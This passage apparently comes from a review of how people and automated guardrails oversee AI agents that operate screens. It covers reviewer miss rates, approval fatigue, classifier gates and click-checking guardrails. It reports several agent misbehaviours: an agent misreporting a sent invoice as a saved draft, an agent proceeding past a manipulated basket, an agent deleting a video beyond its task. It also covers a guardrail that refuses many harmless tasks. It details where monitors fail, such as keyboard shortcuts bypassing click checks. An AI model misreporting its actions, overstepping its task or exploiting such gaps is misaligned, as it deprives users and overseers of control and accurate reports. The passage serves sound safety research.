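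The published averages also imply that people missed 11 of 24 errors with each interface. The slight rise in accuracy, from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37, came entirely from people no longer rejecting right answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new interface. The green ticks may be partly responsible, as the researchers suspect.

People therefore caught 13 of 24 errors, or 54%. If Operator's users did equally well, confirmations would prevent about half of its errors, far short of the 90% reduction in risk that OpenAI reported. The comparison is loose, because judging a researched answer is harder than spotting the wrong dish in a food order. But these reviewers knew their job was to look for errors, and they had several minutes and a full set of screenshots. Someone who answers a pop-up between meetings has much less time and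 information.

### Errors that give no warning

A wrong click that produces an error message is easy to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder errors are to catch when nothing looks wrong. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. The introductory instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

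Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would do little to show whether they had missed a defect.

Few of them were careless. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than the compulsory check, but often what they did could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent wrote code to total a club member's charges and ignored refunds. Running the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not expose this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

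In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of these and fixed it in 26. They fixed it in only two of the other 36 cases. Better programmers probably both choose better tests and understand the results more easily, so the evidence can't account for the whole difference. But the difference is large enough to suggest that reviewers fail mainly because they are looking at the wrong thing. This is encouraging for the design of safeguards, because software can show people the right evidence more easily than it can make them vigilant.

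The study involved code, but misreading a button often causes the same kind of silent failure. For example, an agent presses "Send to customer", the page returns to the list of invoices, and the agent reports that it has saved the draft. Asking the agent whether it saved the draft relies on it to check its own work, as with the coding agent. Looking in the folder of sent messages checks the result directly, as testing the refund does.

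Participants' alertness also seemed to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it may well be due to chance. If the effect is real, more accurate agents are harder to supervise, because their users go longer between visible failures.

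### Supervising an agent on deceptive pages

Unlike those two groups of researchers, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared people who supervise an agent with people who do the task themselves. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, they built 16 websites designed to push visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. One had a pre-ticked consent box, for example, and another slipped an extra item into the basket.

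The first test covered six agents working without supervision, all old by current standards. The agents avoided many of the tricks, but usually by accident, for instance because they took the first reasonable product on the page. Some noticed a problem and continued anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw the extra item in the basket but still went to the checkout because removing it was not part of the task, so reading the screen better would not have prevented the error.

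The researchers then recruited 22 people. Each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator, the best of the six agents, on the other eight. Supervising meant watching a recording of Operator at work. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the rest counted as an objection.

With each design weighted equally, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising the agent. The table in Tang and colleagues' paper shows that supervision improved the result in ten of the 16 tasks, tied at 100% in four and worsened it in two, although their text says it helped in 14. Part of the gain came from caution, because participants often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, whether or not they had spotted the trick. Stopping carried no penalty in the experiment, but at work each unnecessary stop would take some of the user's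 time.

When it worked unsupervised, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations and paused to ask the user about the other five. Its human supervisors did worst on those same five, with avoidance rates from 25% to 82%, compared with at least 90% on each of the others. About 11 people supervised each task, so the individual rates are rough. But they suggest that a confirmation gate can fail even when the agent asks at the right moment, because the person doesn't see what is wrong with the page either.

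Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." The screen was split between the agent's written plan and its live actions, much as in Magentic-UI. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions as a result. Others read only the plan, which cannot show that the agent has misread a button.

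### What a reviewer has to see

A reviewer needs to see the real target of a click to catch a misread screen. The harness can take a new screenshot, mark the point where the click will land, and add the button's name from the page structure if the application provides one. A bookkeeper who sees a marker on "Send to customer" under the words "I will now save the draft" has a good chance of noticing the contradiction.

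For a payment or a message, the reviewer also needs the exact recipient and any amount, taken from the application after the agent has filled in the form. This lets the reviewer catch differences between what the agent reports and what it typed. The approval screen should show the original invoice beside the form, in case the agent misread the invoice.

The third requirement is the state of the application before and after the action. In the pizza order, counting the items in the basket before and after each addition would have exposed the missing item without anyone having to read the log. For the invoice, the software would show a change from "Draft" to "Sent", but only after the email had gone. When no one can undo an action, the comparison only helps the user limit the damage, so the target and the details have to be right before the click.

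The page also has to appear as the agent left it. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks for the cheapest apartment in the wrong place. A summary would name an apartment and a price, and a plain link might open the site with an empty search box. The paper's system reopens the page with the agent's search and filters in place, so the user can see the wrong location and correct it. In a study with 14 people, this reduced the time and effort of checking.

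HANSEL uses a language model to choose which pages to show, and in tests it chose 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary. A page it leaves out could be the one the agent misread. For consequential actions, a fixed rule, such as always showing the payment form and the invoice, would be safer.

Even with the right evidence, participants in Microsoft's third study needed nearly four minutes to check each answer with the faster interface. A person can spend that much time on a few actions in a long task, but not on several hundred.

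## The confirmation-timing study: how often to ask

If people can check only a few of an agent's actions carefully, someone has to decide which ones. An agent that asks for confirmation at every step soon wears out its user's attention. If it asks only at the end, an early misclick can spoil everything after it. For example, the agent might open the wrong customer's account and then enter 11 otherwise correct invoices there.

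*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of confirmations as a scheduling problem. Its mathematical model places checks to minimize the expected time the user needs to finish the task correctly.

### How people track down an agent's mistake

The researchers first watched eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as filling an online basket with pizza ingredients and copying scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. In the most common error, the agent's list of actions did not match the screenshots. In one case the list recorded a click on 4 July, but the calendar on the screen had 9 July selected.

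People usually dealt with an error in four stages. They checked whether the final result was right (confirmation). If it was wrong, they inspected the steps in order from the beginning until they found the first bad one (diagnosis). They told the agent how to fix that step (correction), then waited while it repeated the step and everything after it (redoing). Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, but one of them said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

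### Calculating when to check

The timing model puts a cost in seconds on each stage:

- *c* is the time the user takes to confirm a result.
- *d* is the time to inspect one past step during diagnosis.
- *k* is the time to explain a correction.
- *r* is the time the agent takes to redo one step.

It also needs *p*, the probability that the agent performs a step correctly. Suppose that *n* steps remain, and the next check comes after *L* of them. If all steps are alike, the expected time to finish is

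*T*(*n*, *L*) = *c* + *p*^*L* × *V*(*n* − *L*) + Σ *p*^(*m* − 1) × (1 − *p*) × [*m* × *d* + *k* + (*L* − *m* + 1) × *r* + *V*(*n* − *m* + 1)]

where the sum runs from *m* = 1 to *m* = *L*, and *V*(*n*) is the shortest expected time for *n* remaining steps under the best choice of *L*.

The user always spends *c* on the check. With probability *p*^*L*, all *L* steps were right and only *n* − *L* remain. The sum covers the other cases, one for each step *m* where the first error could be. In each case, the user inspects *m* steps and explains the correction, and the agent redoes everything from step *m* to the check. The repeated steps may contain new errors and still need checking, so the last term has *n* − *m* + 1 steps remaining. A program finds the best schedule by working backwards from the end of the task, where *V*(0) = 0.

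For one of their simulations, Zhou and colleagues used an accuracy of 91% per step, ten seconds to confirm, three to inspect a step and ten to redo one. They leave out *k* when placing checks, because someone has to explain every correction whenever it comes to light. With a single step, the formula becomes *T* = 10 + 0.09 × (3 + 10 + *T*), which gives 12.3 seconds. Checking a 12-step task one step at a time therefore takes 12 × 12.3, or about 147 seconds. The same calculation for longer intervals, and for an agent that is right 99% of the time, gives these totals:

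| When the user checks | 91% accuracy per step | 99% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 147 seconds | 123 seconds |
| After every four steps | 80 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Only at the end | 116 seconds | 21 seconds |

These times include checking, diagnosing and redoing work, but not the agent's first run. At 91% accuracy per step, the agent completes all 12 steps without an error about a third of the time, so stopping it every four steps to check is worthwhile. At 99%, nearly nine runs in ten are free of errors, and one check at the end is best.

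Accuracy can also vary within a task. When the researchers made four steps in the middle of a 16-step task less reliable than the rest, the schedule put more checks there. A developer who knew which screens the agent reads badly, such as a crowded settings page, could likewise schedule more checks on those screens.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent at shopping, image editing and a cooking game, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. Simulating the agent kept its speed and mistakes the same in both conditions. In the cooking game, its mistake was a grounding error, in which it went to the wrong ingredient dispenser, for example the tomatoes instead of the onions.

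Intermediate checks reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came from early errors, where the checks reduced the time by about 29%. They reduced it by about 2% for errors in the middle of a task and increased it by 4.5% for late errors. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because the user had fewer steps to consider.

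The simulated tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the schedule assumed an accuracy of 87.5% to 93% per step. The leading agents now complete most short desktop tasks, so intermediate checks would probably save their users less time on tasks of this length. The case for these checks is stronger for workflows with hundreds of steps, where even a very accurate agent is likely to make at least one mistake. The exact placement of the checks may not matter much, since in further simulations, placing about the right number at random was only slightly slower than following the model's schedule.

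### What the timing model leaves out

The only penalty in the model is time. Redoing a step takes ten seconds whether the agent cropped a picture or paid a supplier, so for an agent that is right 99% of the time, the schedule would put the only check after the payment. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy.

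A rough calculation supports asking for confirmation before irreversible clicks. If the agent gets such a click wrong once in 100 times, a ten-second check is worthwhile when the mistake would take more than 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, of the user's time. A payment to the wrong supplier will usually take longer than that to sort out, and the money may not be recoverable.

That figure and the timing model both assume that the user notices the mistake. In the model's formula, a user who looks at a wrong result always recognises it. But in five of the 40 trials in the researchers' first study, participants failed to identify an error. In three of those, they could see that the result was wrong but could not find the step that caused it. The other two were hotel bookings in which it was unclear what counted as a mistake. Microsoft's reviewers did much worse, missing 11 of 24 wrong answers.

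Under this schedule, a missed error does more damage than the wasted ten seconds. Once the user has approved a result, the model treats every earlier step as correct and starts any later diagnosis from that point. If the bookkeeper overlooks the wrong customer account at the first check, they will not return to that step when something looks odd at the third.

Misperception could also inflate the estimate of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating *p* as the agent works, by counting its successes and failures. If the agent presses the wrong button and nobody notices, the step counts as a success. The estimate then rises, and the schedule moves the checks further apart when they should be closer together.

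### What a 93% approval rate means

The timing model also gives the fiftieth check the same value as the first. Coding agents provide the best evidence on whether people stay equally alert throughout. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97%. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows.

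A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped paying attention. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, so they don't approve everything, though they may have rejected some plans because they wanted something different rather than because the plans were dangerous. Reviewers also disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people who labelled 125 agent actions reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.52), so some approvals that look careless may reflect a different view of the risk.

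Measuring users' attention requires knowing which requests they should have rejected. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the user misses. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a similar test for approvals, in which software blocks the planted action before it can do harm.

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. This figure may understate how often people would refuse when protecting their own files, because the testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval. It is still strong evidence that many people approve requests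 without reading them.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may be because people who click through quickly see more requests, so they make up more of the later group. But even if fatigue explains all of it, five in six people missed the command while they were still fresh. Asking less often would reduce fatigue, but most of these failures need some other remedy.

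### The permission game

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players had to approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over about 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three. People do better when they expect threats, and these players knew they were being tested and faced threats in about 34% of the commands. An ordinary user, who might see a dangerous command once a month, would probably miss a larger share.

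The game also recorded how often players blocked safe commands, which approval rates tend to hide. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. At work, a reviewer who blocks that many safe actions will soon face pressure to approve more of them or to stop reviewing altogether.

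Many people already let agents act without confirmation. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had allowed actions to run without asking. The researchers blame permission requests that are too frequent and too uninformative.

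### Commands and clicks

All of this evidence concerns text commands, which are easier to check than clicks when an agent may have misread the screen. When a coding agent asks to run a command that deletes a folder, the request contains the exact text the computer will run, and an expert who reads it can usually tell what it will do. A request to click at (450,320) means nothing without the screen, and a request to "click Save draft" may only repeat the agent's misreading of the screen.

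Text can also be opaque. The threat players missed most often in the permission game was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored as "analyze". Players approved it 65% of the time, although the log just above the request showed that the script sent data to an outside server. So showing the right evidence is not enough if the user has to look away from the button to find it.

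People probably find a picture of a button easier to judge than a line of code, so the rates from coding agents don't transfer directly to click previews. They could understate how well people judge a clear preview.

Screen-operating agents often don't ask about individual clicks. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the agent asks for permission before it uses each application. The bookkeeper would approve the invoicing program once, and that approval would cover both "Save draft" and "Send to customer". Anthropic trains the agent to avoid risky operations such as transferring funds, but the agent can only avoid those it recognises.

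### Handing routine approvals to a classifier

To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic created auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. In the original design, Claude Code could read files and edit those in the current project without review. Other actions went to the classifier, which first made a quick yes-or-no decision with instructions to block anything doubtful. If it blocked an action, it reviewed the same information again with step-by-step reasoning. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent had to stop and involve the user.

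Anthropic published the error rates for both stages:

| Test | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic actions) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In 300 harmless actions, the quick decision alone would produce about 25 false stops, and the full process about one. However, the full process has a higher miss rate. Its measured rate of 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a considerably higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because the classifier did not review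 file edits.

A later version blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), far better than people did in the experiment, and its performance did not decline over a session. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

### Whether the classifier would catch a wrong click

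In the design Anthropic described, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which could sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the results of earlier commands, which may contain hostile instructions. This makes the classifier a fairly independent check on text commands, because it judges the command itself rather than the agent's account of it.

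The same arrangement would be nearly useless against a misread button. The classifier would receive the request "save this invoice as a draft" and the command click(450,320), and neither shows whether the click will save the invoice or send it. The agent's explanation would only repeat the misreading. The classifier would do better with typed text. It could detect the discrepancy if the user asked for a payment of 7,300 and the agent typed 1,300, but it would have no figure to compare if the user said only "pay the attached invoice".

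Anthropic has nevertheless extended the mechanism to the browser. Its *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says that a classifier compares actions with the user's request before they run, but does not explain whether the classifier sees the page. In the reported tests, almost no attacks using hidden instructions succeeded against recent models, but the tests did not measure how often the classifier stops a misclick. For work involving money or messages sent in the user's name, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises people to stay close and review the agent's actions, or to consider approving them manually.

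A classifier that can see the page has a better chance. In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave models a web page with the target of the next click marked and asked how risky the click was. On 193 real websites, the leading models of the time recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions, such as sending an email or deleting an account. A small model trained for the task recognised 76%. Current models would probably do better, but the researchers point out that a gate that missed even one risky click in 20 would be unacceptable for financial transactions.

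In that test, the mark was always on the element the click would really hit. A classifier with the same information could easily spot the contradiction between "save this invoice as a draft" and a button named "Send to customer". But the name has to come from the click's actual target, not from the agent.

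## The visual confused deputy experiment: checking the click target outside the agent

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, built a guardrail that checks what a click will hit by cropping the part of the screen under it and examining that image without asking the agent. They treat a misplaced click as a security problem and name it after the confused deputy, a much older problem in which a user gets a program to misuse its permissions.

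### From Hardy's compiler to a misplaced click

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run its compiler and name a file to receive debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging notes. The operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the records.

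Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the company and the user, and could not specify which authority it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. With capabilities, a user cannot make the compiler write to a file that the user has no right to change.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the term "confused deputy" to AI agents in its original sense. In its example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access, supplies the figures. The agent reads everything correctly. Checking the employee's permissions instead of the agent's would prevent the leak.

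A visual confused deputy event occurs whenever the element the agent means to press, *e*(perceived), differs from the element at those coordinates on the real display, *e*(actual). Checking permissions does not help here, because the bookkeeper and the agent are both allowed to send invoices. If the agent means to click "Save draft" but clicks "Send to customer" instead, no permission rule forbids the click.

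The definition covers clicks on the wrong element, screens that change before the click, and altered screens. It excludes misread totals and overlooked warnings, because in those cases the click lands where the agent intended. In a demonstration without an AI model, Liu and colleagues altered a screenshot of a test dashboard and showed that clicking what looked like a routine button would open a restricted function.

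*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) also separates choosing an action from locating its target. In its example, an agent correctly decides to paste a review into a product's Description field, but a misleading advertisement leads it to click the Title field. The system hides untrusted content, such as advertisements and reviews, before the agent looks for the target. This lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks only slightly, from 55.12% for an unprotected agent to 53.55%. Hiding the content removes one cause of misplaced clicks, but the model can still misplace a click on a page that contains nothing misleading.

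### A claim that most clicks miss

Liu and colleagues write that 56.7% of agents' actions miss their intended target, citing *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a test of agents that can both click and call software tools directly. This appears to be a misreading, because *OSWorld-MCP* measures how many tasks agents complete, not how many clicks land. The best single model tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 43.3% of tasks and failed the other 56.7%.

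A task can fail even if every click hits its target, for example because the agent has a bad plan, and it can succeed after several misses. An agent that really missed 56.7% of its clicks would hit five targets in a row only 1.5% of the time. Even with retries, it would be unlikely to complete 43.3% of tasks in runs averaging about 20 steps.

The paper also argues that better models will not solve the problem soon, because the best system it lists scored 48.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 92.7%. Clicks still miss often enough to justify a check, but far fewer miss than before, so false alarms on correct clicks matter more.

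### Can an agent check its own click?

According to Liu and colleagues, asking an agent to judge the safety of its own click is circular and can lead to a common-cause failure. This is clearly right if the screenshot is altered or out of date, because the agent can't find the button that is really there, however long it studies the image.

The argument is weaker if the screenshot is accurate and the agent has returned the wrong coordinates. The harness could crop and enlarge the area around (450,320) and ask the same model what the button is. Identifying one button is easier than finding "Save draft" among hundreds of controls, and the model may well answer "Send to customer". A useful check therefore doesn't always need a different model, but it does need different evidence or a different question, and asking the agent "Are you sure this is safe?" provides neither.

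The guardrail's check can become circular in the same way. The guardrail runs outside the agent, but if compromised agent software supplies the screenshot it checks, the cut-out will show the same false button that the agent saw. The guardrail therefore has to take its own screenshot of the display immediately before the click.

### How the guardrail judges a click

The guardrail intercepts each click along with the agent's stated reason for it, then does the following:

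1. It cuts out a square of 100 by 100 pixels centred on the click.
2. A small image model converts the square into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers arranged so that similar pictures have similar lists. The guardrail compares this with the embeddings of stored pictures of permitted and restricted controls.
3. A text model does the same with the agent's stated reason, which the guardrail compares with stored descriptions of safe and dangerous actions.
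4. If either comparison signals danger, the guardrail blocks the click.

It measures the similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

This similarity score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The best-performing version counts only the closest restricted example and the closest permitted example. If a button scores 0.8 against the restricted example and 0.6 against the permitted one, the guardrail treats the button as restricted.

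In the basic set-up, the restricted pictures are mostly buttons in warning colours with labels such as "Delete All". The permitted ones include green "Save" buttons and grey "Cancel" buttons. The text examples are ten dangerous descriptions, such as "disable the system firewall protection", and ten safe ones, such as "save the current document to disk".

The whole check takes about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre graphics processor. An agent may take from a fifth of a second to tens of seconds to choose an action, so users would not notice the delay.

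### Results on four kinds of test

Recall here is the share of bad clicks that the guardrail blocks, and specificity is the share of acceptable clicks that it lets through.

| Test | Bad clicks blocked | Acceptable clicks let through |
|---|---|---|
| Test dashboard | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Real screenshots | 87.4% of 780 | 88.8% of 260 |
| Identical-looking buttons | Image check: 0 of 10; text check: 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 for each check |
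| Scenarios from a benchmark of harmful tasks | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 |

The second row is the best evidence that the guardrail can detect misplaced clicks. Liu and colleagues took 260 screenshots of 26 professional programs from ScreenSpot-Pro and simulated one correct click and three wrong ones on each, for a total of 1,040 clicks. The image check alone caught 83.1% of the wrong clicks. Letting the text check block clicks too caught another 34 wrong clicks without blocking any more correct ones.

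Accuracy ranged from 98% in Photoshop to 75% in Premiere, Blender and PowerPoint, where many small toolbar icons look alike. The paper attributes the errors in those programs to pictures of real controls resembling random pieces of the screen, which suggests that at least some of the simulated wrong clicks landed in random places. A real agent may be more likely to click a similar button next to the right one, which would be harder to detect.

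In the third test, all the buttons were plain grey with labels such as "Send", "Confirm" and "Submit", and only the agent's stated reason distinguished a harmful click from a harmless one. The image check could not tell them apart. The text check sorted all 20 correctly, but the researchers had written the reasons themselves and made the dangerous ones explicit. One was "Sending stolen API keys to external server", and its harmless counterpart was "Sending the weekly project status update".

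The perfect recall in the last row is also weak evidence that the guardrail detects mismatches. Only one of the seven blocked clicks was a mismatch, in which the agent meant to press "Cancel" but was about to press "Install Now". The guardrail blocked the other six because the button looked dangerous, and in several of those the user had asked for the action. The two false stops were an ordinary email and a deletion that the user had requested. No check of the button alone could avoid them, because "Send" looks the same whatever the email contains.

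### A stated reason that repeats the misreading

If the agent misreads the screen, its stated reason for a click repeats the mistake, as do its log entries and questions. An agent about to press "Send to customer" may say "I will now save the draft". The text check will approve the click because that sentence closely resembles "save the current document to disk", one of the guardrail's ten safe examples.

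The image check is then the only protection. It would catch the mistake if "Send to customer" were bright red, but most Send buttons look no more alarming than Save buttons. If the button is plain grey, both checks are likely to pass it and the customer will receive the unfinished invoice. The bookkeeper could add the Send button to the restricted pictures, but the guardrail would then also stop the agent from sending the invoices it was supposed to send.

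The two checks therefore cover less together than the results suggest. The text check performed perfectly on plain buttons when the agent knew it was doing something harmful and wrote this down. Liu and colleagues also tested it on real reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it caught all 50 cases in which they had replaced the reasoning with a dangerous intention. That is good evidence about hijacked agents, but the check offers no such protection when an agent misreads a plain button and presses it by mistake, because the agent's intention is still harmless.

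The flaw is that neither check tests whether the button matches the reason for clicking it. One tests only whether the button looks dangerous, and the other only whether the reason sounds dangerous. The researchers also tried comparing text directly with pictures of buttons on their dashboard, but this classified only three of four cases correctly. They blame the text model, which was trained on captions of ordinary photographs rather than descriptions of software.

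For buttons such as "Submit", the form itself may provide better evidence. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) gives the example of a contact form that secretly sends the user's message to an outsider. The request is harmless, the button is ordinary, and the agent has nothing suspicious to report, so both of the guardrail's checks would probably approve the click. The paper's proposed system reads the form's fields, flags the recipient's address because the user never mentioned it, and shows the address to the user with "Deny" as the default. This evidence comes from the page's code, so it does not depend on the agent reading the screen correctly.

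### The cost of false stops

A specificity of 88.8% means that the guardrail blocks 11.2% of correct clicks. A task that takes 30 correct clicks would have an average of about 3.4 false stops (30 × 0.112). If the errors are independent, only about 3% of such tasks would finish without a false stop (0.888^30). Specificity would have to reach 97.7% for half of them to run uninterrupted.

The errors are probably not independent, because a button that the guardrail misjudges once will look the same next time. The average would still be 3.4 stops per task, but some tasks would then run without interruption while others stopped repeatedly at the same button. A developer could remove many of these stops by adding the misjudged buttons to the permitted examples.

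The false stops also make the correct ones harder to notice. In the experiment, three-quarters of the clicks were wrong, so 96% of the blocks were justified. Suppose instead that an agent misplaces one click in 100. In 10,000 clicks, the guardrail would catch about 87 of the 100 wrong clicks and block about 1,109 correct ones. About 13 out of 14 blocks would then be false alarms, which would readily cause approval fatigue in the person reviewing them.

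Checking fewer clicks would reduce false stops. If the guardrail ran only on the page where the bookkeeper's agent sends invoices or makes payments, and two of the 30 clicks happened there, about 79% of tasks would finish without a false stop. Software can identify that page by its address, without relying on the agent. But a wrong click elsewhere, such as one that opens the wrong customer's account, would go unchecked.

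### Typed text, sequences and unfamiliar controls

The guardrail checks one click at a time, so it can miss harm from anything else the agent does. If the agent types a misread amount into a payment form and then clicks the correct "Pay" button, the guardrail checks only the click. It cannot verify an email's recipient or attachment. An agent that sends an email with a keyboard shortcut bypasses the check.

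The guardrail can also miss a series of clicks that are safe individually but harmful together. Opening a customer's account, editing the bank details and pressing "Save" are all routine, but if the agent has opened the wrong customer's account, the next payment will go to the wrong bank account. The guardrail keeps no record of earlier steps that could reveal the mistake.

Unfamiliar controls are a problem because the guardrail can only compare a button with the examples it has. When Liu and colleagues tested it with text examples from a different set of agent tasks, the classifier rejected every harmless instruction. Adding more examples doesn't necessarily help. When they doubled the text examples from 20 to 40, the number of safe actions let through on the harmful-task scenarios fell from four of six to three. That is a difference of only one click, but it means a company would have to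 test its examples on its own software and keep them up to date.

### DeAction: comparing the action with the request

Two other guardrails examine the whole screen and take the user's request into account. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of them, DeAction, which receives the request, a summary of earlier steps, the current screenshot and the proposed action. It does not receive the agent's reasoning, so a mistaken explanation cannot affect its decision.

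DeAction first quickly approves actions that obviously serve the request. For the rest, a language model looks for malicious instructions on the screen, works out what the action will do, predicts the result, and compares it with the request. If DeAction rejects an action, it sends the agent an explanation and asks for another.

The researchers tested DeAction on 2,264 hand-labelled actions. With its strongest model, it caught 76.8% of the 1,000 actions that departed from the user's request, and 89.9% of the actions it flagged were correctly flagged. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the acceptable actions. It caught 90% of actions that followed malicious instructions, but only 74% of harmful actions the agent took without an attacker's involvement.

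The second figure is more relevant here, but it does not measure misplaced clicks. To get enough examples, Ning and colleagues inserted harmful steps into successful runs. In one run, the agent extracts the subtitles from a video as requested and then deletes the video. This agent has misjudged its task, but it may have read the screen perfectly.

DeAction seems better suited than the two-channel guardrail to catching the bookkeeper's mistake, because it can compare "save this as a draft" with a click on "Send to customer". But it first has to identify the button at (450,320), and it can get this wrong. In one failure, an agent correctly clicked the "Slide" menu in a presentation program, but DeAction flagged the click because it misidentified the target as the "Window" menu. If it instead mistook a wrong target for the right one, it would let the wrong click through.

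False alarms are less disruptive with DeAction because they go to the agent rather than a person. In live tests, DeAction flagged 16% of actions, and the agent eventually produced an acceptable alternative in 78% of those cases. The success rate on ordinary tasks stayed about the same for one agent, fell by two points for another and rose by nearly five for a third. The checks took about seven seconds per step, a quarter of the total time. That may be acceptable for an agent working in the background, but it is about 500 times the delay of the two-channel guardrail.

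### SeerGuard: predicting the next screen

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for phone agents that focuses on the consequences of actions. SeerGuard first refuses plainly harmful requests. Then, before each action, a model receives the request, the current screen and the proposed action, predicts in words what the next screen will show, and judges whether that outcome is safe.

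Predicting the next screen could catch a misread button that looks harmless, provided the prediction is right. If the model predicts a screen confirming that the invoice has gone to the customer, the button's colour no longer matters. On a test of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, SeerGuard's model answered 76.2% correctly, compared with 83.2% for people and 72.7% for GPT-5.1. Guessing would get about half right if the answers were evenly divided.

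On 204 recorded phone tasks, half of them unsafe, the model identified 79.4% of the unsafe ones. Its precision was 66.4%, which implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe tasks. In a separate benchmark with GPT-5.1 as the agent, the published scores imply that SeerGuard reduced the share of harmful tasks completed from 37% to 13%, but raised the share of harmless tasks refused from 1% to 22%.

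Its training data may explain some of those refusals. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy a white T-shirt, and pressing the checkout button is labelled "unsafe" because it leads to an unauthorised payment. A model that learns from such examples will tend to treat any payment as unsafe, including one the user asked for.

| | Two-channel guardrail | DeAction | SeerGuard |
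|---|---|---|---|
| View of the screen | Small square around the click | Whole screenshot | Whole screenshot |
| Sees the user's request | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sees the agent's stated reason | Yes | No | No |
| Caught | 87.4% of simulated wrong clicks | 76.8% of actions that departed from the request | 79.4% of unsafe tasks |
| Wrongly flagged | 11.2% of correct clicks | About 7% of acceptable actions | About 40% of safe tasks |
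| Delay per check | 14 milliseconds | About 7 seconds | About 1.7 seconds |

The percentages come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the three systems. Only the first column reports results for misplaced clicks, and those clicks were simulated. To compare the systems on misperception, a researcher could collect real cases in which an agent clicked the wrong button, mix them with a much larger number of correct clicks, and run all three systems on the same set.

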